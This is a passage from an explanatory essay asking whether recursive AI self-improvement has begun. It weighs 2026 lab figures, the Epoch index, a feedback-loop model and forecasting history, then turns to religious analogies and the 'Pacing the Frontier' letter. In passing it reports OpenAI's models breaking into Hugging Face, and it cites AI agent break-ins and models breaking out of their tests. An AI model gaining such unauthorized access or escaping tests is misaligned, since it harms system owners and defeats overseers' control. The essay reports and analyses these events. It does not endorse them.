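Altman's statements up to the summer can be read as consistent. When he said in the July podcast that "the curve can go one way or another", he was contrasting AI under authoritarian control with AI in the hands of ordinary people, so he could have thought that superintelligence was inevitable but its ownership was still open. The November post doesn't fit this reading, because if every laboratory made the commitment that OpenAI recommended, and the safety problems proved too hard, nobody would build superintelligence. He may have changed his mind since 2025, or he may never have meant the event horizon literally.

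The remaining claim is that a process of self-improvement has started, and supporters and critics agree on how to test it. Sidley bases his case on a prediction that Anthropic's Claude will design and write its own next version, with people playing only a minor part. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand, accepts that measure but told TechCentral that he "would not confidently say" the singularity had begun. He also warned that most of the relevant evidence would at first be inside the companies, so outsiders would depend on what those companies chose to publish. The companies had published a good deal of this evidence by the autumn of 2026.

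## What measurements from 2026 show about self-improvement in AI research

Anthropic and OpenAI now publish figures on how much their own AI systems help to build the next ones. These figures can be used to test one version of the claim that the singularity is already happening, which defines it as AI speeding up the development of better AI. For this to be true, AI must do some of the research, its help must speed up progress, and the faster progress must improve that help enough to keep the acceleration going. AI could do much of the research without speeding up progress, or speed it up once without starting a self-sustaining acceleration. In February 2026 the newsletter *Monday AI Radar 12* announced that "the intelligence explosion has begun" because AI was "meaningfully accelerating its own development". Even if AI was doing so, that doesn't show whether the acceleration can sustain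 itself.

### How much of the research AI does

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The figure uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where it does everything from identifying a problem to putting the solution into use. At AL3 AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction, and at AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

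Anthropic built the index by sampling about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, internal messages and other documents and sorting them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI took part, and a separate Claude model rated the level of AI involvement. Anthropic's product therefore graded its own contribution, using private records that outsiders can't check.

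The index may also exaggerate how suddenly things changed, because it counts tasks that cross a boundary. If many tasks were just below AL4 in February, a modest gain in reliability could have raised them all to AL4. The rise from under 1 to 26 per cent is good evidence that people at Anthropic now supervise more and direct less, but it doesn't mean AI contributes 26 times as much as before.

On 6 September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human work. Before June, they had run for less time than people worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research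 Intern Is Here* notes that the figure measures how much work people hand to agents and can't show how many researchers the agents could replace.

The same post reports that more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully, among those that would take a person four to eight hours, required at least one human intervention. OpenAI's definition allows for this, since an intern works under direction, but it also makes the milestone more modest. People still chose the research priorities, and very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, so its success rates are weak evidence about research in which nobody can quickly tell whether an idea has worked.

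Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that works on tables of data receives data unlike what it has processed before. For each paper, Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent the research question, six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would, on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), and gave them a 2 and a 1.

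The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Nine of the eleven colleagues who had predicted this part of the outcome expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the agents lacked judgement. In the personas study, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small and weak tests, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When automated reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of designing better experiments.

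Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew an AI had written the work, and they might have preferred their own approach. A repeat of one study with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results, but both companies have since released stronger models. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody knows how much of AI progress depends on open-ended research. Agents already do well at improving a system against a clear numerical score. If most progress comes from such work, agents could accelerate it even if they can't write a good conference paper.

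### Whether progress has become faster

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude produced code so quickly that human review became the constraint at Anthropic, which is the human bottleneck that Amdahl's law describes. OpenAI likewise warned that overall progress probably wouldn't rise as fast as its figures for code and experiments. In August 2026, its researchers ran more experiments per person than at any time since its records began in January 2025, but they also had much more computing power.

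In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but it didn't believe the pace had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites much higher figures from the company. Staff surveyed in April estimated their own productivity gain at about fourfold, and the amount of code merged per engineer had risen about eightfold since 2024. The reported gain was therefore much larger for code output than for research as a whole.

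The survey figure is the least reliable. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), by METR, a non-profit group that tests AI models, criticised Anthropic's use of staff surveys because people rarely give well-calibrated answers to them. METR had shown this in 2025, when it asked experienced programmers to do real tasks with and without AI tools. The programmers took 19 per cent longer with the tools but believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. AI tools have improved a great deal since then, but people may be no better at judging how much time the tools save them.

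The Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure from outside the AI companies, shows steady progress. It combines models' results on many tests into a single scale. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated the trend since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. The best scores began rising faster in about April 2024, but that was ten months before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, so the use of agents in research can't explain the acceleration.

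The slope is also close to what we would expect from older trends. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the index rises by about 6.5 points each time a model's effective computing power grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7). Effective computing power is the amount of computing used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Training computing has grown by a factor of four to five a year, and one common estimate is that algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year. Together they would multiply effective computing power by 12 to 15 a year and raise the index by 16 to 18 points. That leaves no extra progress to attribute to self-improvement, but the check is rough because companies have disclosed little about training since 2024.

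AI could still be speeding up research even though the trend line is straight. A model released in September reflects research from earlier months, when Claude led less of the work. Progress may also be getting harder, as it did in chip design, in which case AI's help might have kept the line straight. Anthropic argues in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* that public tests can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development and that the evidence has to come from inside the laboratories.

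In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark went further and told his audience that the growth rate of AI was itself increasing (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 458*). He listed AI achievements that included passing the bar exam in 2023 and winning silver and then gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024 and 2025. Much like Kurzweil's chart of great inventions, a list of milestones can't show this, because there is no common unit for comparing the step from silver to gold with the step to the next achievement.

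### Whether faster progress feeds itself

Cunningham, of METR, and his colleagues, most of them economists, modelled how strong the feedback would have to be for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI would keep improving at an increasing rate even if the number of researchers and the supply of computers stayed fixed. They chose this question because some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any technology that contributes to its own improvement, while others use it only for one that has fully automated the process. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that become infinite at a finite date, a stricter meaning than Good's.

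The condition about fixed inputs matters because the inputs have been growing fast. Leading companies roughly doubled or tripled their staff each year, and the world's computing capacity for AI has grown about 3.3-fold a year. If the index began to rise faster, higher spending alone could be the cause.

In the model, better algorithms produce more capable AI, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. The strength of the loop is the product of the strengths of its links, so acceleration sustains itself if:

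r × u × c > 1

In this formula, c is the number of index points gained when algorithms become *e* times as efficient, and u is the rise in research effort for each extra index point. The quantity r is the percentage by which efficiency eventually improves when research effort rises by 1 per cent, and it accounts for ideas becoming harder to find.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling each year, so r is about 1. With c at 6.5, u has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent, for each gain in efficiency to lead to a larger one. At that value, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises the index by 0.065 points, which adds about 1 per cent to research effort, which leads to another 1 per cent gain in efficiency. At any lower value, each gain is smaller than the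 one before.

To estimate u, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start and, generously, that the fourfold gain in the April survey was real by the end. That gain comes to about 9 per cent per point. They concluded that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration but was getting stronger.

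On these figures, r × u × c is about 0.56. Each 1 per cent improvement in algorithms would therefore lead to a total improvement of about 2.3 per cent, including all its after-effects, and then the process would stop. In terms of Yudkowsky's reactor, the feedback loop is real, but k is below one. To sustain itself, the loop would have to be nearly 1.8 times as strong, which would have required researchers to become roughly ten times as productive over those 16 index points, rather than four times.

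The conclusion depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows well. Estimates of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, for example, range from 1.5 to 10 times. Putting each into the formula, with research effort still tripling every year, gives very different thresholds. (Initial training is the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text.)

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | r | Extra research effort needed per index point |
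|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Initial training of small models | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5 times | Initial training of the largest models | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times | Initial training | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | All stages of development | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times | All stages of development | 2.10 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, a return of 9 per cent would already be enough. But that return depends on the fourfold gain, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely an overestimate. If research effort had only doubled, which is the most that Anthropic's August statement suggests, the return would be about 4 per cent per point, below every threshold in the table.

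A more serious problem is that 9 per cent is an average. Cunningham and colleagues expect the return to rise as models improve, because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. If a fourfold gain had all come in the last eight of the 16 points, the return over those eight would have been about 19 per cent, above the 15 per cent threshold. The acceleration could therefore have recently become self-sustaining even though the average is below the threshold. More frequent measurements could detect this if they didn't depend on people's beliefs about their own productivity.

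Some of the newest evidence affects both u and the threshold. In July OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. It probably wouldn't have used so much computing on agents unless they were valuable, which suggests that u has risen. But if research effort grows faster without a matching rise in algorithmic progress, r is smaller and the threshold is higher.

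### Growth spurts and other feedback loops

Even a loop that passed the threshold might not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues describe two necessary processes, only one of which agents can improve. If each uses half of the computing power, perfecting that one can at most double overall efficiency. By their figures, a doubling adds about 4.5 points to the index, or three to four months of progress at the recent rate. They call such an episode a growth spurt, and researchers in the middle of one might easily mistake it for the start of an explosion.

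Computing power could be the main obstacle to anything longer. Agents may produce more ideas than a company has computers to test, and some improvements only help larger models. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, the share of its chips running experiments on that class of model fell by 59 per cent within a week. Researchers used the freed chips for other models, which made up for about 85 per cent of the reduction. OpenAI seems to have had more experiments waiting than its chips could run.

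An acceleration might also be limited to tasks that machines can check, such as speeding up code, proving theorems and improving test scores. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration and think it more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would be consistent with a year in which AI solved famous mathematical problems but failed to write an acceptable research paper. A narrow acceleration could meet their condition without producing anything like Hanson's jump in economic growth.

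Altman's loop, in which revenue pays for more computers, could add to the loop inside research. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first three months of 2026, an annualised growth rate of 81 times, though part of this was business taken from competitors. The revenue loop is slower than one that runs inside software because it requires building chips and data centres. Cunningham and colleagues left it out of their calculation partly for that reason, so their threshold applies only to the research loop.

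Passing the threshold wouldn't necessarily make growth infinite at a finite date either. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Forethought, 2026), a mathematical analysis, concludes that this outcome is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest, and that some kinds of growth are faster than exponential but never reach infinity. For example, if a quantity X grows at the rate X ln X, its growth rate keeps rising, so it meets the test for self-sustaining acceleration, but X remains finite at every date, as it does on Kurzweil's double exponential curve. The paper also stresses how long each trip round the loop takes. A strong loop with long delays can still be slow, as with Fermi's delayed neutrons.

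### Opposing readings of the same figures

Amodei wrote in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". A few days later his company, Anthropic, described recursive self-improvement as a model building its successor fully autonomously, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*. By that definition it hadn't started, because Claude didn't work fully autonomously in any of the areas Anthropic measured. Amodei's statement is reasonable if he meant that companies have automated a growing part of AI development.

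In a September paper, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, write with OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Clark and others that no intelligence explosion has occurred yet. Their statement is compatible with Amodei's. Pachocki still warned about accelerating AI in a blog post published around the time of OpenAI's progress report. He urged companies to slow down voluntarily and called for mandatory safety rules, as Kahn (2026) describes in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

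There is more room for disagreement about what comes next. Cunningham and colleagues quote Clark's May 2026 estimate of a 60 per cent chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028. In a 2025 METR study, the typical expert gave a 20 per cent chance that the growth rate of effective computing power would triple by 2029, and the typical superforecaster, someone with a strong record of predicting events, gave 8 per cent. These forecasts aren't directly comparable, because they concern different outcomes and the METR study is older, but all of them place the decisive change in the future.

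### Results that would settle the question

A sustained rise in the Epoch index of much more than 16 points a year would strongly support the view that the singularity is already under way, provided computing power and staff grew no faster than before. A voluntary slowdown like the one Amodei proposes could be a better test. If companies stopped adding computers and their models kept improving at an increasing rate, research by AI would be the obvious explanation. A pause at a single company or on a single model is less useful, as the movement of chips at OpenAI shows.

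Companies could also measure the effect directly, as Cunningham and colleagues propose, by giving randomly chosen groups of researchers more or less capable models and comparing how much each group achieves. If a model one index point better made research 15 per cent more productive, as measured by results, the loop would be at their threshold. If agents in tests like those of Kirgis and colleagues regularly produced work that the original authors would accept, that would remove one of the main reasons to think people still hold the process back.

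Other results would suggest that a singularity, if one happens at all, lies in the future. If Claude came to lead 80 per cent of Anthropic's research while the Epoch index kept rising at its present rate, that would suggest that human judgement, computing power or harder problems were offsetting the gains. Any large effect would then have to wait until someone removed those limits. A sudden acceleration after the last human tasks disappeared would be closer to the event that Good and Vinge expected. A constant rate of increase on its own is evidence against the view that a singularity is already under way, but it doesn't show that one is coming later.

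For now, the laboratories produce most of this evidence. Anthropic chose the tasks for its index, OpenAI decided what counts as an intern, and the productivity estimates come from the two companies' employees. Companies may have reasons to emphasize rapid automation, which impresses investors and can support a case for regulation, but a company that fears regulation may prefer to emphasize how much work people still do. Epoch's index and the test by Kirgis and colleagues come from outside the laboratories. Both give a more modest picture than the internal figures, but outsiders can't observe how the newest research is done.

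Anthropic plans to host evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its employees'. The evaluators could check how Claude assigned the automation levels and whether the reported gains in speed lead to better models. Altman and Musk made their July declarations before Anthropic published its index or OpenAI published its account of its research intern.

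## Why people place the singularity in the present

Altman and Musk announced the singularity before the best evidence about it was public. They may have relied on what they had seen inside their own companies, but critics have looked for other reasons. Some say forecasters declare that it has arrived because their predicted dates have passed, or that executives profit from the announcement. Others compare belief in the singularity to a religion. People may also announce it to influence what others do.

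It is unclear how common accounts of an ongoing singularity are. The best-known count of AI predictions includes only forecasts with dates, so it leaves out everyone who says the singularity has already begun. Most people whose declarations attract attention are famous or already write about the subject, so they may not be typical. Without a count, readers can test the explanations only against individual cases.

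### Dates that run out

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) uses a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for a machine with roughly human abilities. Where a forecaster gave a range, Armstrong took the midpoint. In 34 of the 95 cases, or 36 per cent, the date was 16 to 25 years after the forecast. Fifteen of the dates had already passed without such a machine, and those forecasts were clustered in much the same way.

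One explanation for why forecasts cluster about twenty years ahead is that such a date is convenient. It is close enough to make a researcher's work seem important, but too far away for anyone to prove the forecast wrong during that stage of the researcher's career. The clustering doesn't show that forecasters choose dates for this reason, though. Someone who honestly believed that AI had the same 3.4 per cent chance of arriving in any given year would give even odds of it arriving within about twenty years, whether they made the forecast in 1970 or 2010.

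Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts made much the same predictions. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains why this finding was a mistake, and both men agreed. They had misread a spreadsheet column as recording expertise, when it recorded how each person had reached a prediction. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec each appeared on both sides of the comparison. AI Impacts didn't have time to redo it, but had already sorted the forecasters in an edited version of the data into four groups, and considered this the best available substitute. Armstrong calculated that 54 per cent of researchers working on general AI had chosen a date 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47 per cent of futurists, 27 per cent of other AI researchers and 13 per cent of everyone else. The groups are small, and people who expect general AI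 soon are more likely to choose to work on it.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes-Garreau law, which Kevin Kelly named in 2007. It holds that forecasters place AI near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of the predicted dates, or 22 per cent, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so the law failed. But the test doesn't rule out a looser version, in which people prefer dates they expect to live to see. For example, a 40-year-old who predicts AI in twenty years doesn't fit Kelly's law, but she may well hope to benefit from the AI.

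Missed forecasts do not seem to explain why Musk, Tyler and Altman place the singularity in the present. When a predicted date passes without the event, a forecaster can admit the mistake, choose a later date or say that the event has happened in some less obvious way. Musk missed his date for AGI, but he chose a later one and announced the singularity as something separate. Tyler never set a date, and Altman was using the present tense long before any date of his could have passed. In his 2017 blog post *The Merge*, he wrote that the merger of people and machines had already started, and gave phones and social media as evidence.

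So predicted dates that passed without a singularity explain few of the known cases. But they do show an advantage of saying that the singularity is already in progress, since this doesn't require predicting a date that could turn out to be wrong.

### What company heads gain

Musk's critics have a simpler explanation, which is that he has to keep persuading investors that Tesla is really an AI and robotics company. Electrek's *Musk claims Tesla will 'make AGI' after years of wrong AI predictions* argues that, given Tesla's results, its valuation makes sense only if that is true. Tesla delivered 1.63 million cars in 2025, 9 per cent fewer than the year before, and its revenue fell to $94.8 billion, the first annual fall in its history. Investors nevertheless valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, nearly sixteen times its revenue.

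Musk does have an interest in making Tesla look like the leading AI company, but Electrek has no direct evidence that this motivated his announcements. Some of the facts it reports fit that explanation poorly. Tesla's share price had changed little overall in three years, so the announcements had no obvious lasting effect on it. Musk had also founded a separate company, xAI, which told its investors that it would build the AI for Tesla's robots. Tesla shareholders sued him over his use of Tesla's resources there. Founding xAI was an odd choice if his only aim was to promote Tesla as an AI company. His missed forecasts, including annual promises of self-driving cars from 2019 to 2025, are consistent with either misleading investors or sincere overconfidence.

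People with similar interests also talk about the singularity differently. Huang, who sells the chips that most AI companies depend on, dismissed it as made up. Amodei, who runs a direct competitor of OpenAI, avoids the word. When Altman wrote *The Merge*, OpenAI was a non-profit laboratory with no product. He was already an investor and had a reputation to build, so he wasn't disinterested, but he can't have started placing the singularity in the present because he was selling chatbots.

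Warnings are just as hard to interpret. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Altman told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". He also said that the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. This seems to go against his interests, since a slower company sells less. A skeptic could reply that warnings make the product sound powerful and that strict rules would burden smaller competitors. But if boasts and warnings both count as signs of a commercial motive, neither can show whether there is one.

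Better evidence would be a gap between what executives say in public and what they say in private. Internal documents eventually showed such a gap at the tobacco companies, whose executives knew smoking was dangerous while publicly denying it. Even then, a motive would affect only how far people should trust the speaker. The takeoff might still have started even if Altman had every reason to exaggerate.

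### A kingdom that has already come

The religious comparison usually concerns future singularities. In a detailed 2008 article on what he called apocalyptic AI, Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, found that popular books by Moravec and Kurzweil shared a pattern with ancient Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. The believer feels out of place in the present world, expects a perfect one to replace it, and hopes to enter the new world in a purified body. In the technological version, people escape death by copying their minds into machines.

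Some Christian theology also places an expected event in the present. In *The Parables of the Kingdom* (1935), the Welsh scholar C. H. Dodd argued that Jesus taught that the kingdom of God had already arrived in his own ministry, not that it was about to come. Dodd called this view realised eschatology (eschatology is the study of the last things). Part of his case depended on a Greek verb in Mark's Gospel, which most translators render as "is at hand" but Dodd took to mean "has come".

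Dodd was partly answering Albert Schweitzer, who had argued that Jesus expected the world to end very soon and was mistaken. Dodd's reading involved no failed prediction. It also fit with the world looking ordinary afterwards, because the kingdom as he understood it would not stop ordinary life. Altman's singularity likewise arrived while most people were getting on with their lives.

Altman also expects most of the effects to come later, which brings him closer to a compromise that the theologian Oscar Cullmann proposed in 1946. Cullmann compared Christians to people in a war whose decisive battle is over but whose Victory Day has not come. The claim that humanity is past the event horizon but hasn't yet built superintelligence has the same form. Neither claim can be confirmed yet, because people can be sure which battle was decisive only once they know how the war ended.

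Dodd's claim differs from Altman's in the kind of evidence that can test it. Dodd was interpreting what Jesus taught, which scholars debate by reading ancient texts. Altman was describing machines, and researchers can measure whether those machines speed up the work of building better ones. People also have more control over AI, since companies can switch off their computers, whereas Christians don't expect to postpone the kingdom of God by agreement.

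Geraci's pattern also doesn't fit the present-tense accounts well. Altman promises that people will still love their families and swim in lakes, so he is hardly describing an escape from a corrupt world. Shalizi puts the singularity in the past, but he offers no salvation and aims to lower expectations. Even a close resemblance to the pattern can't show that a forecast is false. People have prayed for relief from disease for thousands of years, for example, and some of those diseases now have cures.

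### Festinger's study and the challenge to it

Psychologists have suggested how a failed forecast could become a claim of success. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter described a group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed she received messages from aliens. She expected a flood to devastate North America on 21 December 1954, and flying saucers to rescue her followers the day before. Neither came. Early on the 21st, Martin announced that, according to a new message, her group had spread so much light that God had spared the world.

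The psychologists reported that the members had shunned publicity until then but now eagerly sought converts. They argued that facts that contradict a deeply held belief cause discomfort, which Festinger named cognitive dissonance, and that winning over other people relieves it. Applied to AI, the theory predicts that people who have staked their reputations on a date for the singularity will insist, once the date passes, that the singularity has come in some less visible form.

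When a religious prediction fails, believers sometimes decide that a different event took place on the predicted date. The American preacher William Miller taught that Christ would return to earth by 22 October 1844. When Christ did not return, some of Miller's followers concluded that he had begun a new stage of his work in heaven that day, and their movement became the Seventh-day Adventist Church.

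Martin's group now looks like a poor example. The University of Michigan unsealed Festinger's papers in early 2025, according to the history site Bunk. Thomas Kelly, an independent scholar, used them to check the book in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025) and found that the group had been recruiting for months before the flood was due. In April 1954 Martin reported that an alien had told her to search for followers. In August one of her main supporters, the physician Charles Laughead, sent an announcement to more than fifty editors and publishers. The psychologists wrote that apparently none had printed it, but the magazine *Roundhouse* had.

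The book also interprets similar events differently. In early December, Martin and a follower spent more than an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell her a cemetery plot, and the book treats this as part of the quiet period. On 18 December she lectured an air force sergeant for an hour and a half, and the book treats this as a sign of energetic recruiting.

Thomas Kelly argues that Riecken also caused the story's climax. The group called him Brother Henry and believed he had great spiritual importance. When the saucers failed to appear, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him and spoke passionately about keeping the faith. Martin wrote the message that rescued the prophecy only after Riecken went back in and declared his doubts had vanished. She later recanted, and the group dissolved.

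Researchers who studied other groups after failed prophecies generally did not find the surge of recruiting that Festinger described. The cases people remember are also biased toward movements that survived their failed date, as the Adventists did, because these are easier to find than movements that collapsed within weeks.

Not everyone accepts that this overturns the theory, according to a report in The Debrief quoted in *Did Leon Festinger commit some sort of research fraud?* (SocraticGadfly, 2025). In the forum discussion *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, a reader argued that the psychologists are a better example than Martin, because they made a prediction themselves, saw it fail and then campaigned for it more energetically than ever. But researchers who misreport a study also have careers to protect, so their behaviour isn't clear evidence of dissonance either.

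For the singularity, a direct study would be more useful than evidence from any flying-saucer group. Researchers could trace the people behind the fifteen failed forecasts in the 2012 database and count how many dropped the idea, how many chose a new date, and how many said that AI had arrived after all.

### Expectations that change what they describe

Announcing the singularity, for whatever reason, may change what other people do. Sociologists of expectations, among them Harro van Lente and Nik Brown, study how promises about a technology attract money and organise work before the technology exists. Moore's law is a standard example. By the 1990s chip companies were publishing shared roadmaps based on it. Each company planned for the next doubling because it expected its suppliers and competitors to do the same, and this planning helped make the forecast come true.

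A claim that something has already started may have a stronger effect than a forecast. Managers who expect a singularity in 2045 can wait, while those who think it began last year may fear that their company is already late.

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, uses the term "social singularity" for the extreme case, in which people cause a break in society by expecting a technological singularity. Society then "acts as if the technological threshold were already under way", or treats it as inevitable. The break can therefore come years before any superintelligent machine, or without one. His model is the self-fulfilling prophecy. If enough customers believe that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound.

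AI resembles the bank only in part. A bank's survival depends directly on what its customers believe, but a machine does not become able to do research because people think it can. Belief brings in money and talent, which help only if the problem can be solved, as when European princes paid alchemists for centuries without getting any gold.

Jedlička also describes the opposite case, in which people believe a singularity is coming and fear it enough to stop the research, so the forecast fails. This makes dated forecasts harder to judge, since a missed date might mean the forecaster misread the technology or that the warning worked.

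He mainly criticizes writers who expect AI to take power from people gradually while the public looks on. He thinks such passivity is unlikely because people have resisted new machines before. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. He cites hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage training data and the American screenwriters' strike as early signs of a similar reaction to AI, but accepts that present protests are too small to halt its spread. In his account, a social singularity begins when the reaction is strong enough to redirect AI's development. He doesn't say how large a change would count, and by a loose standard any new regulation would qualify.

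### Reassurance and alarm

Altman's 2025 essay describes the sort of calm public that Jedlička doubts. If the takeoff has started and life is still pleasant, readers may conclude that nothing needs stopping. Altman didn't conclude this himself; he wanted researchers to solve the alignment problem, making AI systems reliably act on what people really want over the long term, before anyone made superintelligence cheap and widely available. "Gentle" describes how the process feels at the beginning, and a comfortable first year is weak evidence about a time when, by his own forecast, robots will be building other robots.

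Some AI company employees used the same developments as a reason to act. On 28 July 2026, three days after the podcast in which Altman said people were now in the singularity, they published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives had signed it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wrote that the leading AI companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for setting the pace of automated AI development.

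Their argument depends only on a reasonable chance that automation is near, because an international agreement may take years to prepare and no company wants to slow down alone. They did not claim that a singularity had begun, and they weren't asking anyone to slow down yet. Governments that built tools early would waste some effort if AI progress levelled off, but those that waited might have no time to build them if it sped up.

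OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. OpenAI wrote in its endorsement that the world might need to slow AI development "at some point in the future". Within days, the company and its head had therefore described the situation in different tenses. A count based on LinkedIn profiles put the signatories at 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's, though many employees at these companies don't do research.

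Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that the phrase "emerging risks" was too soft. He argued that readers could take it to mean today's models breaking out of their tests, while the signatories could privately mean machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was ambiguous but defended it because it let people with different fears sign the same request. Similarly, Altman, Musk and Hassabis could all seem to agree that the singularity was here or very near because none of them had to define it exactly.

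Politicians responded quickly. On 4 August Congressman Josh Gottheimer backed the letter in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition* (2026) and called for mandatory rules. A month later, in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the sponsors of three state AI laws described recent behaviour by AI agents as a warning shot. This looks like the kind of chain Jedlička has in mind, but both statements rely heavily on break-ins that had already happened, so the politicians might have reacted much the same way if nobody had mentioned a singularity.

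Promoters and debunkers often make the same claim about timing for opposite purposes. Altman and Kevin Kelly both describe progress as a smooth curve on which life always feels ordinary. Altman uses this description to reassure people that something extraordinary is under way, while Kelly uses it to persuade them that nothing extraordinary is happening. Barrat accepted Altman's statement that the singularity had begun but saw it as a reason for alarm.

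Farrell and Shalizi's history can also support more than one conclusion. If the singularity began two centuries ago, people might decide that AI is nothing new and leave it unregulated. But the same history includes child labour in the cotton mills, which the law was slow to deal with, and that delay gives readers a reason to favour regulating AI sooner.
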